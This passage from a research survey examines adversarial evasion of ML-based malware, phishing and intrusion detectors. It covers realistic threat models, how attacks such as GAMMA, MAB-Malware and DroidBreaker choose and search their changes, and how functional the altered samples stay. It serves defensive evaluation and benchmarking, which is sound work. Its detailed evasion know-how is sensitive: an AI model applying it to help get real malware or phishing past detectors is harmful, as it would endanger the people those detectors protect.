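Apruzzese and colleagues question the assumption behind all of these explanations, that a shared suite would be worth having. They argue that real attackers use simple tactics and rarely need the algorithms that researchers study, so a suite copied from image research would measure the wrong threat. The idea for their paper came from a 2022 research seminar, where several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess".

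Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, which experts had to review by hand. Most of these phishing pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

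This evidence is suggestive, but it could easily have missed a skilled attacker because the 9,000 samples were those near the detector's threshold. An attacker who follows Biggio and colleagues' advice and aims for the lowest possible score would produce pages that score well below the threshold, which the sample would exclude. A finished page also doesn't usually reveal how its author chose the changes. On a slide near the end of their 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

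Apruzzese and colleagues' argument about the money and effort an attack takes does not depend on what attackers have done so far. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. By query count, the usual measure, the winners' attack was almost twice as efficient, but an attacker short of time might have preferred the third-place team's. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in money and none measured human effort.

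Real systems also contain more than one model. Facebook's spam detection, another case study, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and the system does not respond immediately. An attacker has to get past every layer and learns little from each attempt.

The case is even stronger for intrusion detection. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that these systems report to the network's own staff, so an outsider can't normally see a verdict, let alone a score. An attacker with enough access to read the output could try changes until one worked, without using gradients. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection,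 but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others and reports no new search for cases.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared the access that outsiders have to real models with the access that researchers assume. The assumptions behind all six kinds of attack they examined, including evasion, occurred in practice. But researchers tended to assume that attackers had more access than they really do, particularly by allowing them too many queries. The respondents worked on many kinds of AI, so the survey can't show how often outsiders can query a malware or phishing detector.

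### What a benchmark should take from this

Apruzzese and colleagues' argument is about how attackers search for changes. Gradients are still useful in a benchmark because they help testers quickly find changes that evade a detector. If a permitted change makes the detector accept a piece of malware, the weakness exists whether an attacker would find it by calculation, by guesswork or not at all.

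*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to pick promising positions and values in a file, then tries several candidates. The paper notes that an attacker without gradients could choose candidates at random and keep the best one, and it assumes the attack would otherwise be much the same. But a random search may need many more attempts, so a success rate obtained with gradients is weak evidence of how much effort the same attack would take a criminal.

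The argument is stronger against the choice of permitted changes. A suite that only makes small changes to known phishing pages would miss the largest group in the company's data, the pages that looked like nothing in the training set. It would also miss the old tricks if its designers left them out as too simple. Query budgets should include very small ones, and zero for systems that give outsiders no answer. EXE-Bench shows that a benchmark need not copy the image suite in this respect, because its attacks search using only the detectors' answers, with at most 500 queries each.

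Simple attacks are not a sufficient test either. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) criticises an earlier benchmark of phishing detectors for relying on simple changes, such as adding internal links or shortening web addresses. Against some detectors, these changes made the phishing pages look more malicious than before. A detector may pass such a test only because the changes were poorly chosen, and a more careful attacker could still evade it with a few queries.

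## How researchers build an attack: permitted changes and search method

An attack on a security classifier has two parts. The capability set is the changes the attack may make to a sample, and the search strategy is how it chooses among them. *Raze to the Ground* changed both parts of an earlier phishing attack. It added 14 new kinds of page edit and used the detector's score to choose edits, which the earlier attack had not done. The new attack evaded all the detectors with just 30 queries, but that result alone doesn't show how much of the success came from the new edits and how much from the search.

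*REPLICANT* finds the same problem throughout Android research. When researchers introduce a new search method together with new changes, a mediocre search may look good because the changes are so effective. Writing the attack as a formula makes it easier to keep the parts separate.

### The general formula

Scano and colleagues state the attacker's task as a minimisation. With g for the detector's score, as before, it reads:

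minimise g(φ(h(z, t))) over t in {0, 1}ᵏ, subject to ‖t‖₀ ≤ λ

Here z is the original malicious sample and k is the number of changes in the capability set. The vector t has one entry for each of these changes, 1 if the attack makes the change and 0 if it doesn't. The function h returns the sample with the chosen changes made. The feature mapping φ and the zero threshold are the same as before. The expression ‖t‖₀ is the number of ones in t, and λ is the perturbation budget, here the largest number of changes allowed. Attacks that query the detector also have a query budget Q, so the number of queries q must satisfy q ≤ Q.

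The capability set determines k and h, and the search strategy is the procedure for finding a good t. Trying every t is rarely possible. For example, with 1,000 permitted changes and a budget of three, there are about 166 million ways to choose exactly three.

Some variants of the formula allow fractional entries in t, so that an attack can make a change partially. Others treat t as an ordered sequence because the result depends on the order of the changes.

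### What the attacker knows

The threat model limits the choice of search. In *SpacePhish*, the benchmark that *Raze to the Ground* extended, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) assume a phisher who knows some of the detector's features but can't query it. They argue that phishers invest little in any one page because most attempts fail and blocklists soon catch the page. A phisher who spreads a link on social media also can't know which detector each victim uses. Without the detector's output to guide a search, the attacker makes a set of edits planned in advance.

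SpacePhish tests 18 detectors against 12 attacks, which combine four levels of attacker access with three targets (the page's address, its content, or both). The first attacker is an ordinary phisher. The second knows some details of how the detector computes its features, the third can tamper with the features during extraction, and the fourth can alter the finished vector just before the model receives it. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that the last two make feature-space attacks realistic, since an attacker who can write to the vector doesn't need to find a page that matches it. This is correct, but such an attacker must already control part of the detector and may find it simpler to overwrite the verdict, which requires no adversarial example.

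Most other attacks assume that the attacker can query the detector. They differ in whether the detector returns a score or only a label, and in whether the attacker knows which features it uses.

### Permitted changes in different domains

*Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes structural changes to a Windows program, which affect how the file is organised but not what it does when it runs, from behavioural changes, which rewrite or repackage the code while keeping its purpose. The paper's attack, GAMMA, makes only structural changes, adding up to 2.5 megabytes of material from 75 sections of benign programs in places where the computer will never execute it. The source of the material matters greatly, because adding random bytes instead had very little effect on the detectors.

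Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, released gym-malware, a public environment in which a program learns to alter Windows malware. The program can make changes such as renaming parts of a file, adding unused material or compressing the whole file. The details of each change, such as the new name, are random, which keeps the number of options down to a few dozen. Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MAB-MALWARE*, object to this randomness. They argue that material that has fooled a detector once will probably do so again, so they treat each change together with its content as a single option.

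On Android, many attacks transplant code from benign apps. Scano and colleagues' attack, DroidBreaker, makes smaller changes to six kinds of component, including permissions, web addresses and calls to system functions. It can inject new components and obfuscate existing ones so that the detector no longer recognises them. Obfuscation can remove some of the evidence against an app instead of only outweighing it with injected components.

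To attack a phishing detector, researchers edit a phishing page's HTML while trying to keep the page's appearance and function. Some edits add invisible elements that change the proportions a detector measures, such as the share of links leading to other sites. Others rewrite a suspicious element in an equivalent form that the detector's rule doesn't cover.

These edits can differ in difficulty. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) assigns each feature change a cost and gives the attacker a total budget, whereas the general formula just counts changes. Half of the phishing samples could evade detection at a cost of 2 or less, and more than 80% of the lowest-cost successful evasions relied on three low-cost surface features of the page. All the types of model tested were about equally robust, because the attacker could change the same low-cost features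 each time. A different estimate of what phishers find easy would change the assigned costs and could change this result.

### Constrained changes to network flows

Many intrusion detectors receive only summary statistics for each flow, such as its duration and packet rate, so researchers often alter the statistics directly. Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022), in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, try to keep these changes realistic. Their method, A2PM, uses flows of the same attack type to learn which values are normal, and treats numbers and categories differently.

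For a numerical feature, A2PM records the smallest value m and the largest value M. It then raises or lowers the feature by

P = (M − m) × ε

where ε is a random number between 0.1 and 0.3, and cuts off the result at m or M. If a feature ranges from 0 to 200 and ε is 0.2, the change is 40. For categories, A2PM replaces a whole group of values with another combination that occurred in the data, so that the values fit each other. The port and protocol stay fixed, since the intrusion may depend on them.

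Vitorino and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a flow from Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. Two older methods, designed for images, added a marker that closes or resets the connection, which the attack needs to keep open. One of them also assigned the flow to two ports at once. A2PM made the flow longer and its packets less frequent, and Vitorino and colleagues judged the result valid.

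The published numbers don't support that judgement. If the duration is in microseconds, the original flow lasted about 109 seconds at 0.0825 packets per second, or nine packets. The altered flow lasts 119 seconds at 0.0429 packets per second, or 5.1 packets, but its average gap of 19.4 seconds between packets would fit about seven. No real flow has all these values. The method for numerical features assumes they are independent, but duration, packet rate and average gap are not. A2PM avoids glaring contradictions between categories, but it can still produce the kind of arithmetical mismatch that Dyrmishi and colleagues warned about.

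### What the search tries to minimise

The formula limits the number of changes and otherwise cares only about the score. GAMMA instead charges for size. In the notation above, with s in place of t because its entries can be fractions, it solves:

minimise g(φ(h(z, s))) + μ · C(s), subject to q ≤ Q

An entry of 0.4 in s means the attack adds 40% of the corresponding benign section. C(s) is the number of bytes added, and μ is the penalty per byte.

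Demetrio and colleagues tested GAMMA with penalties from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ per added byte. At the lowest penalty, a megabyte of new material adds 0.001, which hardly matters beside a score between 0 and 1. At the highest, a single kilobyte adds as much as the whole range of the score, so the search mostly tries to keep the file small. With 500 queries per sample and the benign material placed in new sections, a detector built from decision trees still flagged 14% of the malware at the lowest penalty and 57% at the highest. The average amount of added material fell from 1,227 to 356 kilobytes. A success rate for GAMMA therefore means little unless the penalty is reported with it.

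### Random, greedy and gradient-based search

A random search makes permitted changes in random order until the sample evades the detector or the budget runs out. It needs only the detector's verdict and serves as a baseline for more elaborate methods.

A greedy search uses scores to make the best available choice at each step. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack ranks pieces of benign code by how much each contributes to a lower score. Another Android attack, EvadeDroid, picks changes at random and keeps only those that reduce the score. Greedy methods are simple but can miss changes that work only in combination. Several of the phishing features in SpacePhish, for example, depend on whether a proportion crosses a threshold. The first few added links may not change such a feature, so a greedy search would discard them.

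With white-box access, an attacker can estimate the effect of every change at once, as Scano and colleagues do with their matrix E of each change's effects. For a linear detector, the attack makes the λ changes that lower the score most according to wᵀE. For other differentiable detectors, such as neural networks, the effect of one change depends on the others, so DroidBreaker makes a few of the most promising changes, recalculates the gradient and repeats. If two changes add the same feature, its value adds up to 2 where only 0 and 1 are possible, so DroidBreaker resets it to 1.

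A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but adding a feature moves its value from 0 to 1, so on a neural network the ranking is only an estimate. Detectors built from decision trees are common in practice but have no usable gradient, so attacks on them need another kind of search.

Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish gradient-driven searches, which follow gradients, from problem-driven searches, which alter real objects and observe the result. DroidBreaker has a version of each. Without access to the model's internals, it begins with six queries, one for each kind of component. Each query includes all the candidate changes of one kind, to test whether that kind affects the score. Grouping the changes saves many queries, though helpful and harmful changes of the same kind could cancel out. DroidBreaker then runs a genetic algorithm.

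### A genetic search, round by round

A genetic algorithm improves a group of candidate combinations through a process that roughly imitates evolution. In GAMMA, each round has three steps. Selection keeps the candidates with the lowest values of the objective. Crossover makes new candidates by joining the first part of one to the rest of another. Mutation occasionally changes an entry at random. GAMMA normally needs the detector's scores because selection has to compare candidates that the detector still flags.

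Suppose an attack may use at most three of six changes, A to F, and the unaltered malware has a score of 1.0. Alone, A lowers the score by 0.2, B by 0.3 and D by 0.1, while C, E and F each raise it by 0.1. But combining C and E lowers the score by 1.0 on top of their individual effects. The attacker doesn't know these effects and sees only total scores. The group has four candidates.

| Round | Candidate | How the search made it | Score |
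|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D | Random | 0.7 |
| 1 | C, F | Random | 1.2 |
| 1 | B, E | Random | 0.8 |
| 1 | B, D | Random | 0.6 |
| 2 | C, E | C from "C, F" and E from "B, E" | 0.2 |
| 2 | A, E | A from "A, D" and E from "B, E" | 0.9 |
| 2 | B, F | B from "B, D" and F from "C, F" | 0.8 |
| 2 | A, B, D | B from "B, E" and D from "A, D", plus A by mutation | 0.4 |
| 3 | B, C, E | B from "B, D" and the rest from "C, E" | −0.1 |

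After the second round, selection keeps the best four of the eight candidates: "C, E", "A, B, D", "B, D" and "A, D". One of the next crossovers adds B to "C, E", which brings the score below zero. If the search finishes its third round, it will have used 12 queries.

A greedy search would have failed. It would try all six single changes and pick B, then add A, then D, reaching the limit of three changes with a score of 0.4 after 15 queries. It would never try C with E, because each looks harmful alone. The genetic search found the pair because it could still use the worst candidate of the first round, "C, F", to build a new one. It was also lucky, since other random choices might not have combined C and E within the budget. If every change had an independent effect, testing each one alone would have been more efficient, since six queries would reveal the best three.

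GAMMA works similarly, with groups of ten and up to 510 queries. Demetrio and colleagues also adapted it to detectors that return only labels. They assign a score of zero to any candidate that the detector accepts and infinity to any that it rejects. Because all rejected candidates score the same, the search has to find its first success by chance. It often does, because adding a large amount of benign material is usually enough to evade these detectors. The search then tries to make the addition smaller. With a penalty of 10⁻⁶ per byte and 500 queries, the decision-tree detector still flagged 21% of the malware when GAMMA had only labels and 22% when it had scores. However, the label-only version added an average of 830 kilobytes, compared with 643 for the version with scores.

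### Tree search and bandits

In tree search, each point in the tree is a version of the sample, and each branch from it is a further change. The search goes to the version with the best average result so far, tries some continuations, and uses their outcomes to update the averages along the path. AdvDroidZero uses this kind of search on Android apps and relies on the detector's scores.

Song and colleagues consider this unnecessarily complicated for Windows malware, because most of their changes have the same effect in any order and a successful sample usually needs only one or two. They therefore treat the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player chooses between slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Each change, together with its content, is one machine. The attacker wants to use the change that has worked best so far, but must also try others in case one is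 better.

Their attack, MAB-Malware, needs only labels. For each machine it keeps two counts, α and β, which both start at 1. It increases α when the machine's change is essential to an evasion and β when the change fails. To choose a machine, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each one from a beta distribution with average α / (α + β), then uses the machine with the highest draw. A machine with three successes and one failure has counts of 4 and 2, so its draws average 0.67. A new machine's draws are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so if these were the only two machines, the attack would still try the new one a third of the time. As a machine's counts grow, its draws vary less, and the attack relies more on past results.

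Credit can easily go to the wrong change, so after a success MAB-Malware removes the changes one by one and checks whether the sample still evades the detector. It then replaces the remaining changes with smaller versions where it can. Only a change that remains after this reduction receives credit. If a successful change included particular content, the change and its content together become a new machine that the attack can use on later samples.

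MAB-Malware did much better than GAMMA and gym-malware in a first comparison, but the three attacks were permitted different changes. Song and colleagues therefore tested other search methods using MAB-Malware's set of changes. MAB-Malware's bandit search still did much better than random choice, while tree search barely improved on random choice. This second comparison is stronger evidence for the bandit than the first. The evidence against tree search is weaker because Song and colleagues had to adapt a method designed to disguise the authorship of source code, and another version might have done better.

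Adding new machines also makes it harder to separate the permitted changes from the search method, since the set of options grows as the attack succeeds. DroidBreaker instead shrinks the set by discarding changes that have no effect on the target before the main search begins, so two detectors may face different sets of changes. To compare detectors carefully, researchers need to state whether "the same capability set" means the set before or after such adjustments.

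### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards for good outcomes, and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Unlike most of the other search methods, this method can apply what it learned from earlier samples to new ones. However, training takes many attempts against either the target or a substitute.

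Anderson and colleagues' agent takes a 2,350-number summary of the file as input and chooses a change. It receives a reward of 10 if the detector then labels the file benign, and nothing otherwise. It may make up to ten changes per file. A longer sequence would make it harder to tell which change deserved the reward. In early tests, the agent tended to repeat one change, which would be easy for a defender to recognise.

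Anderson and colleagues trained the agent on 50,000 changes, then tested it on new files. It evaded the detector with 24% of files from a general malware collection, compared with 23% for random changes. The agent also led by one point on two other types of malware and by three on ransomware. Each test used at most 200 files, so a one-point lead is two files or fewer and could easily be chance. Anderson and colleagues had also expected the set-up to favour the agent, because the information it received about each file overlapped with the features the detector used. The success rates are therefore some evidence of how well the permitted changes work, but almost no evidence that the agent had learned to choose among them.

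### When to stop and what to check

An attack needs a rule for when to stop, and that rule affects the result. DroidBreaker's genetic search stops as soon as the sample evades the detector. GAMMA continues after a success to reduce the score or the size further, until it reaches its budget or stops improving.

| Attack | Answers it uses | Search | Limit per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| gym-malware, by Anderson and colleagues | Labels | Reinforcement learning | 10 changes |
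| GAMMA, by Demetrio and colleagues | Scores or labels | Genetic | 10 to 510 queries |
| MAB-Malware, by Song and colleagues | Labels | Bandit | A fixed number of attempts |
| SpacePhish, by Apruzzese and colleagues | None | None | One set of edits |
| A2PM, by Vitorino and colleagues | Labels | Repeated random changes within learned limits | 50 rounds |
| DroidBreaker, by Scano and colleagues | Model details or scores | Gradient or genetic | Set numbers of changes and queries |
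| *REPLICANT* | Labels | Reinforcement learning | 20 queries |

A2PM shows how much the limit on rounds can matter. Vitorino and colleagues allowed 50 rounds, while *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023) allowed 30 and *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) allowed 15. In Vitorino and colleagues' test on traffic from connected devices, a neural network's accuracy on malicious flows did not fall below 50% until round 43. With either of the lower limits, the attack would have ended while accuracy was still above 50%, and the network would have looked considerably more robust.

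Researchers also need to ensure that the altered sample is still valid. Some rely on the design of the changes. For example, GAMMA adds only material that never runs, so Demetrio and colleagues saw no need to test each file. Others run every candidate in a sandbox during the search, which is slow. Demetrio and colleagues say that such an attack took almost four minutes to make 100 queries, and that GAMMA could make 1,400 in that time. At their own timings of 0.6 to 0.9 seconds per query, GAMMA would make only about 260 to 400, which is still clearly faster.

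Before the search, DroidBreaker makes all the candidate changes together and tries to rebuild the app. If that fails, it splits the changes into smaller groups until it finds the ones responsible, then discards them. After the search, it runs the finished app and compares its behaviour with the original's. MAB-Malware also tests its finished samples, and puts the original back in the queue if the altered version behaves differently. This gives the attack another chance to succeed, so an evaluation should also count the queries from the second attempt.

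### REPLICANT and the decision to query

*REPLICANT* (August 2026) is the clearest example of an attack that separates the permitted changes from the search method. Its search works with any set of permitted changes, provided the attacker knows how each one affects the features. In the experiments, the changes were code fragments that earlier researchers had collected from benign apps. Of these fragments, 3,143 affect the features DREBIN uses.

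In REPLICANT, the attacker receives only labels from the target and treats evasion as a series of decisions. At each step, one part of the policy selects whether to submit the current version to the detector or modify it further. If it selects modification, another part picks the change. The sequence ends when a submission succeeds or the number of steps reaches a limit H. Attacks such as gym-malware query the detector after every change, whereas REPLICANT can make several changes between queries.

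The rewards reflect this trade-off. A successful evasion earns H points, and each change or rejected submission loses one. Suppose H is 50, later rewards are not discounted, and a sample needs six changes. An agent that submits the sample after every change gets five rejections and earns 50 − 6 − 5 = 39. An agent that submits only once earns 42 if it makes eight changes, two of them unnecessary, and 44 if it recognises that six are enough.

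The agent learns these judgements by attacking a substitute detector trained on different data. Early in training, nearly every submission fails, so the agent could learn never to submit. The training procedure therefore forces a submission at least every ten steps and doesn't penalise it for failing. It also rules out changes that would add nothing new or would conflict with earlier ones.

The trained policy can keep modifying a sample after the real target rejects it, whereas a sample prepared in advance against the substitute is fixed. In the experiments, policies evaded their targets 82% more often, in relative terms, than samples that had fooled the same substitute.

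To isolate the effect of learning, *REPLICANT* includes a version that chooses at random when to submit and what to change. It also gives earlier Android attacks the same code fragments and the same access to the target. Under these conditions, random choice did about as well as AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid, which suggests that the changes themselves account for much of such attacks' success. However, those two attacks were designed to use the target's scores and here had to use the substitute's instead.

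The experiments calculate how each fragment changes the features instead of building and scanning every altered app. This made it possible to run 379,680 attacks, but it assumes that the recorded changes are complete. In Pierazzi and colleagues' transplantation attack, the predicted changes were incomplete. If REPLICANT's fragments also add unrecorded features, the real detector may classify the finished app differently. The calculation also can't show whether that app still runs.

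## Whether an altered sample still works

An altered piece of malware is a valid adversarial example only if it escapes detection and still does what the original did. Researchers normally check the first condition on every sample, but many check the second on only a few samples with a weak test, or assume it holds because the permitted changes look harmless. A program that the attack has broken poses no threat, but if it escapes detection, it raises the attack success rate as much as a working one.

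### Changes that should have been safe

In their 2018 work on gym-malware, Anderson and colleagues allowed only changes that should leave a Windows program's behaviour unchanged, and assumed that the altered files were "functional by construction". They then ran ten randomly chosen evasive files in a virtual machine, and only eight worked. Two failures are enough to refute the assumption, but ten files are too few to estimate precisely what share still work (the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 94%).

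After corresponding with the developers of the file-editing library they had used, Anderson and colleagues came to believe that the changes were sound and that unusual files caused the problem. Some malware deliberately violates the rules of the Windows file format, because Windows still loads the file but analysis tools have trouble reading it. A library designed for well-formed files can break such a file when editing it.

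Song and colleagues later tested gym-malware's changes more strictly. They applied each change separately to 50 malware samples and compared how the altered and original files behaved in a sandbox. Only 93 of 253 altered files (37%) still behaved as before. Three different changes each left 11 of 47 files working, which suggests that rewriting the file with the library caused most of the damage, whatever the change. When Song and colleagues rebuilt most of the changes with another library and extra checks, 217 of 225 files (96%) kept their behaviour. An attack's functional rate, the share of altered samples that still behave as the originals did, therefore depends heavily on the quality of its code.

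### Four levels of testing

Most of the evidence on how often altered samples still work comes from Android, where researchers have used tests that vary widely in strictness. Stricter tests let fewer broken apps through, but a broken app can pass even the strictest.

| What the test requires | A broken app that would still pass |
|---|---|
| The attack's tools can rebuild the app | One that the phone refuses to install |
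| The app installs | One that crashes as soon as it starts |
| The app launches without crashing | One whose screens work but whose malicious part doesn't |
| The app behaves like the original while running | One that fails only in situations the test never triggers |

Scano and colleagues report that for two attacks, GenDroid and EAGLE, the only check was that the altered apps could be rebuilt. Most developers of other attacks also installed some apps, and several launched them and had a person or a random tapping tool work the screen. Launching an app reveals little about whether the harmful part of malware still works, because that part often runs in the background without showing anything on the screen or writing to the log.

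*DMLDroid* (2025), which describes an Android detector and an attack on it, goes somewhat further by running the original and altered apps in an emulator with random taps and comparing their behaviour logs. More than 95% of the altered apps passed this test. However, random taps may reach little of an app's code and may reach different parts in each run.

Berger, Hajaj and Dvir (2020), in *When the Guard failed the Droid*, used a simpler test on thousands of apps. They installed each app on an emulator, ran it for one second and checked the log for crashes. Of the original malware, 90% passed. After the six attacks they tested, the rate ranged from 17% to 82%. These percentages must refer only to the apps that installed, since 90% of the 6,087 originals is more than the 4,331 that installed. Counting all the apps, 64% of the originals worked, compared with 11% after the attack that altered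 both the code and the manifest. Testing the unaltered malware is essential, because otherwise apps that already failed on the emulator would be counted as broken by the attack.

Berger and colleagues also checked whether the altered apps were still malicious, but their test can't show this. An app passed if no more VirusTotal engines flagged it than had flagged the original, so even an empty file would pass. After the attack on both code and manifest, 99.9% of the apps were flagged by fewer engines than before, but only 24% of those that installed could run for a second without crashing. Berger and colleagues conclude that an evasive app is useless to an attacker if it doesn't work.

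### Retests of published Android attacks

In June 2026, Scano and colleagues applied all four levels to their own attack, DroidBreaker, and to three earlier ones. They generally tested whether 100 altered apps per attack could be rebuilt and installed, then ran a random 50 on a physical phone. One tool worked through each app's screens in a fixed order, while another recorded calls to functions relevant to security, such as those for storage and networking. Each pair of original and altered apps ran for four minutes. An altered app passed the final level if it caused no fatal error, ran none of the injected calls, and used every recorded function that the original had used.

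| Attack | Rebuilt and installed | Ran without a fatal error | Matched the original's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE, released apps | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
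| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

Pierazzi and colleagues' published code built only four of 100 apps against DREBIN and none against SecSVM. Their attack places transplanted code behind a condition that is never true, so the code stays in the file but doesn't run. The transplantation tool could not handle the compiled form of this condition. After Scano and colleagues rewrote the condition, every app could be rebuilt and installed, but none of the 50 they ran got past start-up, because Android's built-in code check rejected classes that the tool had added by mistake. Checking only whether the apps installed would have given a functional rate of 100% instead of zero.

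After Scano and colleagues removed the faulty classes, all 50 sampled apps ran. They give the number that behaved like the originals as 32 in their table but 38 in their text, so the functional rate is either 64% or 76%. They attribute the mismatches to the added conditions, which can affect how an app runs even though the code behind them has no effect.

Scano and colleagues could not get ADE to produce any apps from their data, so they tested altered apps that ADE's developers had released. These all installed, but 30 of the 50 they ran crashed. In some cases, ADE had renamed a component in one place but not in another, so the app looked for something that no longer existed.

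A third of the apps AdvDroidZero altered could not be rebuilt. Some of the rest crashed because the benign code it had inserted referred to missing classes or tried to access parts of the system without permission. Another 14 of the 50 ran without a fatal error but did not match the originals.

DroidBreaker's four failures show that the test isn't perfect. Two of the apps resist repackaging and broke even when Scano and colleagues took them apart and rebuilt them unchanged, so an attacker using DroidBreaker would still be unable to use them. For the other two, the recording tool could not capture a complete trace. Those two may have worked, so the true number of working apps could be as high as 48.

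### Comparing programs that vary from run to run

Malware may behave differently each time it runs, depending on the state of the machine, the network or a random choice in its own code. A test that required identical behaviour would fail some unaltered programs. Scano and colleagues reduce the variation by working through each app's screens in a fixed order, but they compare only one run of the original with one run of the altered app.

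*Tarallo* checks whether altered Windows programs still work by running each program five times before the attack and five times after it. The test takes the calls that the original made in every run and requires each of them to appear in at least one run of the altered version. The altered program passed in 89% of cases. *Tarallo* treats this as a lower bound, because chance variation may explain some of the failures. But the test could also pass a program that the attack had damaged, because it ignores anything that the original did in only some of its runs.

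Another approach is to measure how much the unaltered malware varies from one run to the next and allow the altered versions to differ by about as much. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which introduced a Windows attack called MalGuise, ran every original twice and set the limit at the 99.5th percentile of the differences between the two runs. More than 91% of MalGuise's files stayed within the limit.

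*PhantomCall* (2026) uses the same procedure for an attack that adds harmless functions to Windows programs. It compares two traces by their Levenshtein distance, counted in calls instead of bytes, and divides the result by the length of the longer trace. Depending on the detector and its threshold, 86% to 97% of the altered programs passed. Of the 1,706 tested, 147 failed. Of these, 64 behaved too differently from their originals, and the other 83 made fewer than 20 calls, although their originals had made at least 20 in both runs. In many cases, the added material had moved data that the malware reads from a fixed position in its own file.

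This procedure's weakness is that the most erratic programs set the limit for all the others. With 300 programs, only one or two lie above the 99.5th percentile. If their traces differ by 60% between runs, an altered copy of a program whose traces never vary could differ from its original by almost as much and still pass. A separate limit for each program would be fairer but would take more than two runs of each original. *PhantomCall* also leaves out malware that made fewer than 20 calls in the sandbox, so its functional rates don't cover programs that hide their behaviour there.

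### Correcting the attack success rate

The number that matters to a defender is the share of samples that evade detection and still work. It follows from two other shares:

evading and working = (share that evades) × (share of the evading samples that work)

Scano and colleagues estimate it by multiplying each raw attack success rate by the attack's average functional rate. With 40 queries per app, AdvDroidZero evaded DREBIN on 84% of the apps in the older of their two datasets. After the correction, its success rate is 48%. DroidBreaker falls only from 94% to 86%. (Strictly, 84% times 56% is 47%. Nearly all of AdvDroidZero's corrected figures for this dataset fit a rate of 57%, so Scano and colleagues probably multiplied by an unrounded average.)

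The correction clearly improves on the raw figure, but the 48% is imprecise because it relies on a sample of only 50 apps. A result of 28 out of 50 has a 95% interval of about 42% to 69%, so the corrected success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 58%, even if the 84% is exact.

The calculation also assumes that apps that evade detection are as likely to work as apps that don't. Scano and colleagues drew the apps from those generated against all the detectors, which may include some that failed to evade. If 84% of the altered apps evade and 56% work, the share that does both could be anywhere from 40% to 56%.

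Whether an altered app evades detection and whether it still works are probably not independent. A heavily flagged app may need more changes to evade detection, and each change could break it. Sometimes the same edit both evades detection and breaks the app. One of Berger and colleagues' attacks moved permission requests to a place that neither the detector nor Android checked, so the app ran without the permissions it needed and crashed.

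An attack can break many apps without evading detection much. Berger and colleagues' most evasive attack cut DREBIN's detection rate from 96% to 1% and left only 24% of the installed apps working. The attack that altered only the code left even fewer working, 17%, but DREBIN still detected 84%.

Using one average functional rate for both datasets is another simplification. AdvDroidZero modified an average of 3,817 components per app in the older dataset and 9,317 in the newer one. If the larger modifications broke more apps, the average is too low for the older dataset and too high for the newer one.

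The apps that could not be rebuilt raise a further question. Only 66 of AdvDroidZero's 100 apps could be rebuilt, yet 42 of the 50 in the next test ran. A random 50 from the full 100 would have included about 33 that could run at all, so the 50 almost certainly came from those that had been rebuilt successfully. If the raw 84% includes apps that were never rebuilt, the correction needs another factor:

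0.84 × 0.66 × 0.56 = 0.31

If the raw figure already counts those apps as failures, the result stays near 48%. The published description fits either reading.

*PhantomCall* avoids the independence assumption by testing only samples that evaded the detector. Against MalConv, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the attack evaded detection on about 99% of samples, and 87% of the evasive samples tested kept their behaviour. Multiplying these rates gives about 86% of samples that both evade detection and keep their behaviour, at least for malware active enough in the sandbox to qualify for the test.

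### When researchers test their rivals

Scano and colleagues designed both the test and the attack that did best on it. The same is true of Song and colleagues' comparison with gym-malware. MalGuise also did best under the test in its own paper, where fewer than half the files from a rival attack, MMO, kept their behaviour. Researchers can repair their own attack until it passes their test, and they have more reason to look for excuses when it fails than when a rival's does. They may also run a rival's old code with newer tools than its developers used.

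Favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking here. Scano and colleagues contacted Pierazzi and colleagues, tried several configurations and repaired the code twice. A crash at start-up is also hard to blame on a biased test. The comparison of behaviour leaves more room for dispute, but DroidBreaker serves as a rough control. It went through the same procedure with only four failures, so chance variation and recording faults are unlikely to explain most of AdvDroidZero's 22.

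The exact rates are less certain than the ranking, because the definition of "working" can favour one attack design over another. Scano and colleagues require that injected calls never run, which favours attacks that add inactive code. PhantomCall's added functions are meant to run and do nothing, so all its programs would fail under a general rule against running injected code, even those that still do everything the original did. Scano and colleagues list their test code as public, so other groups can check the results or change the rules.

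### Traffic and phishing pages

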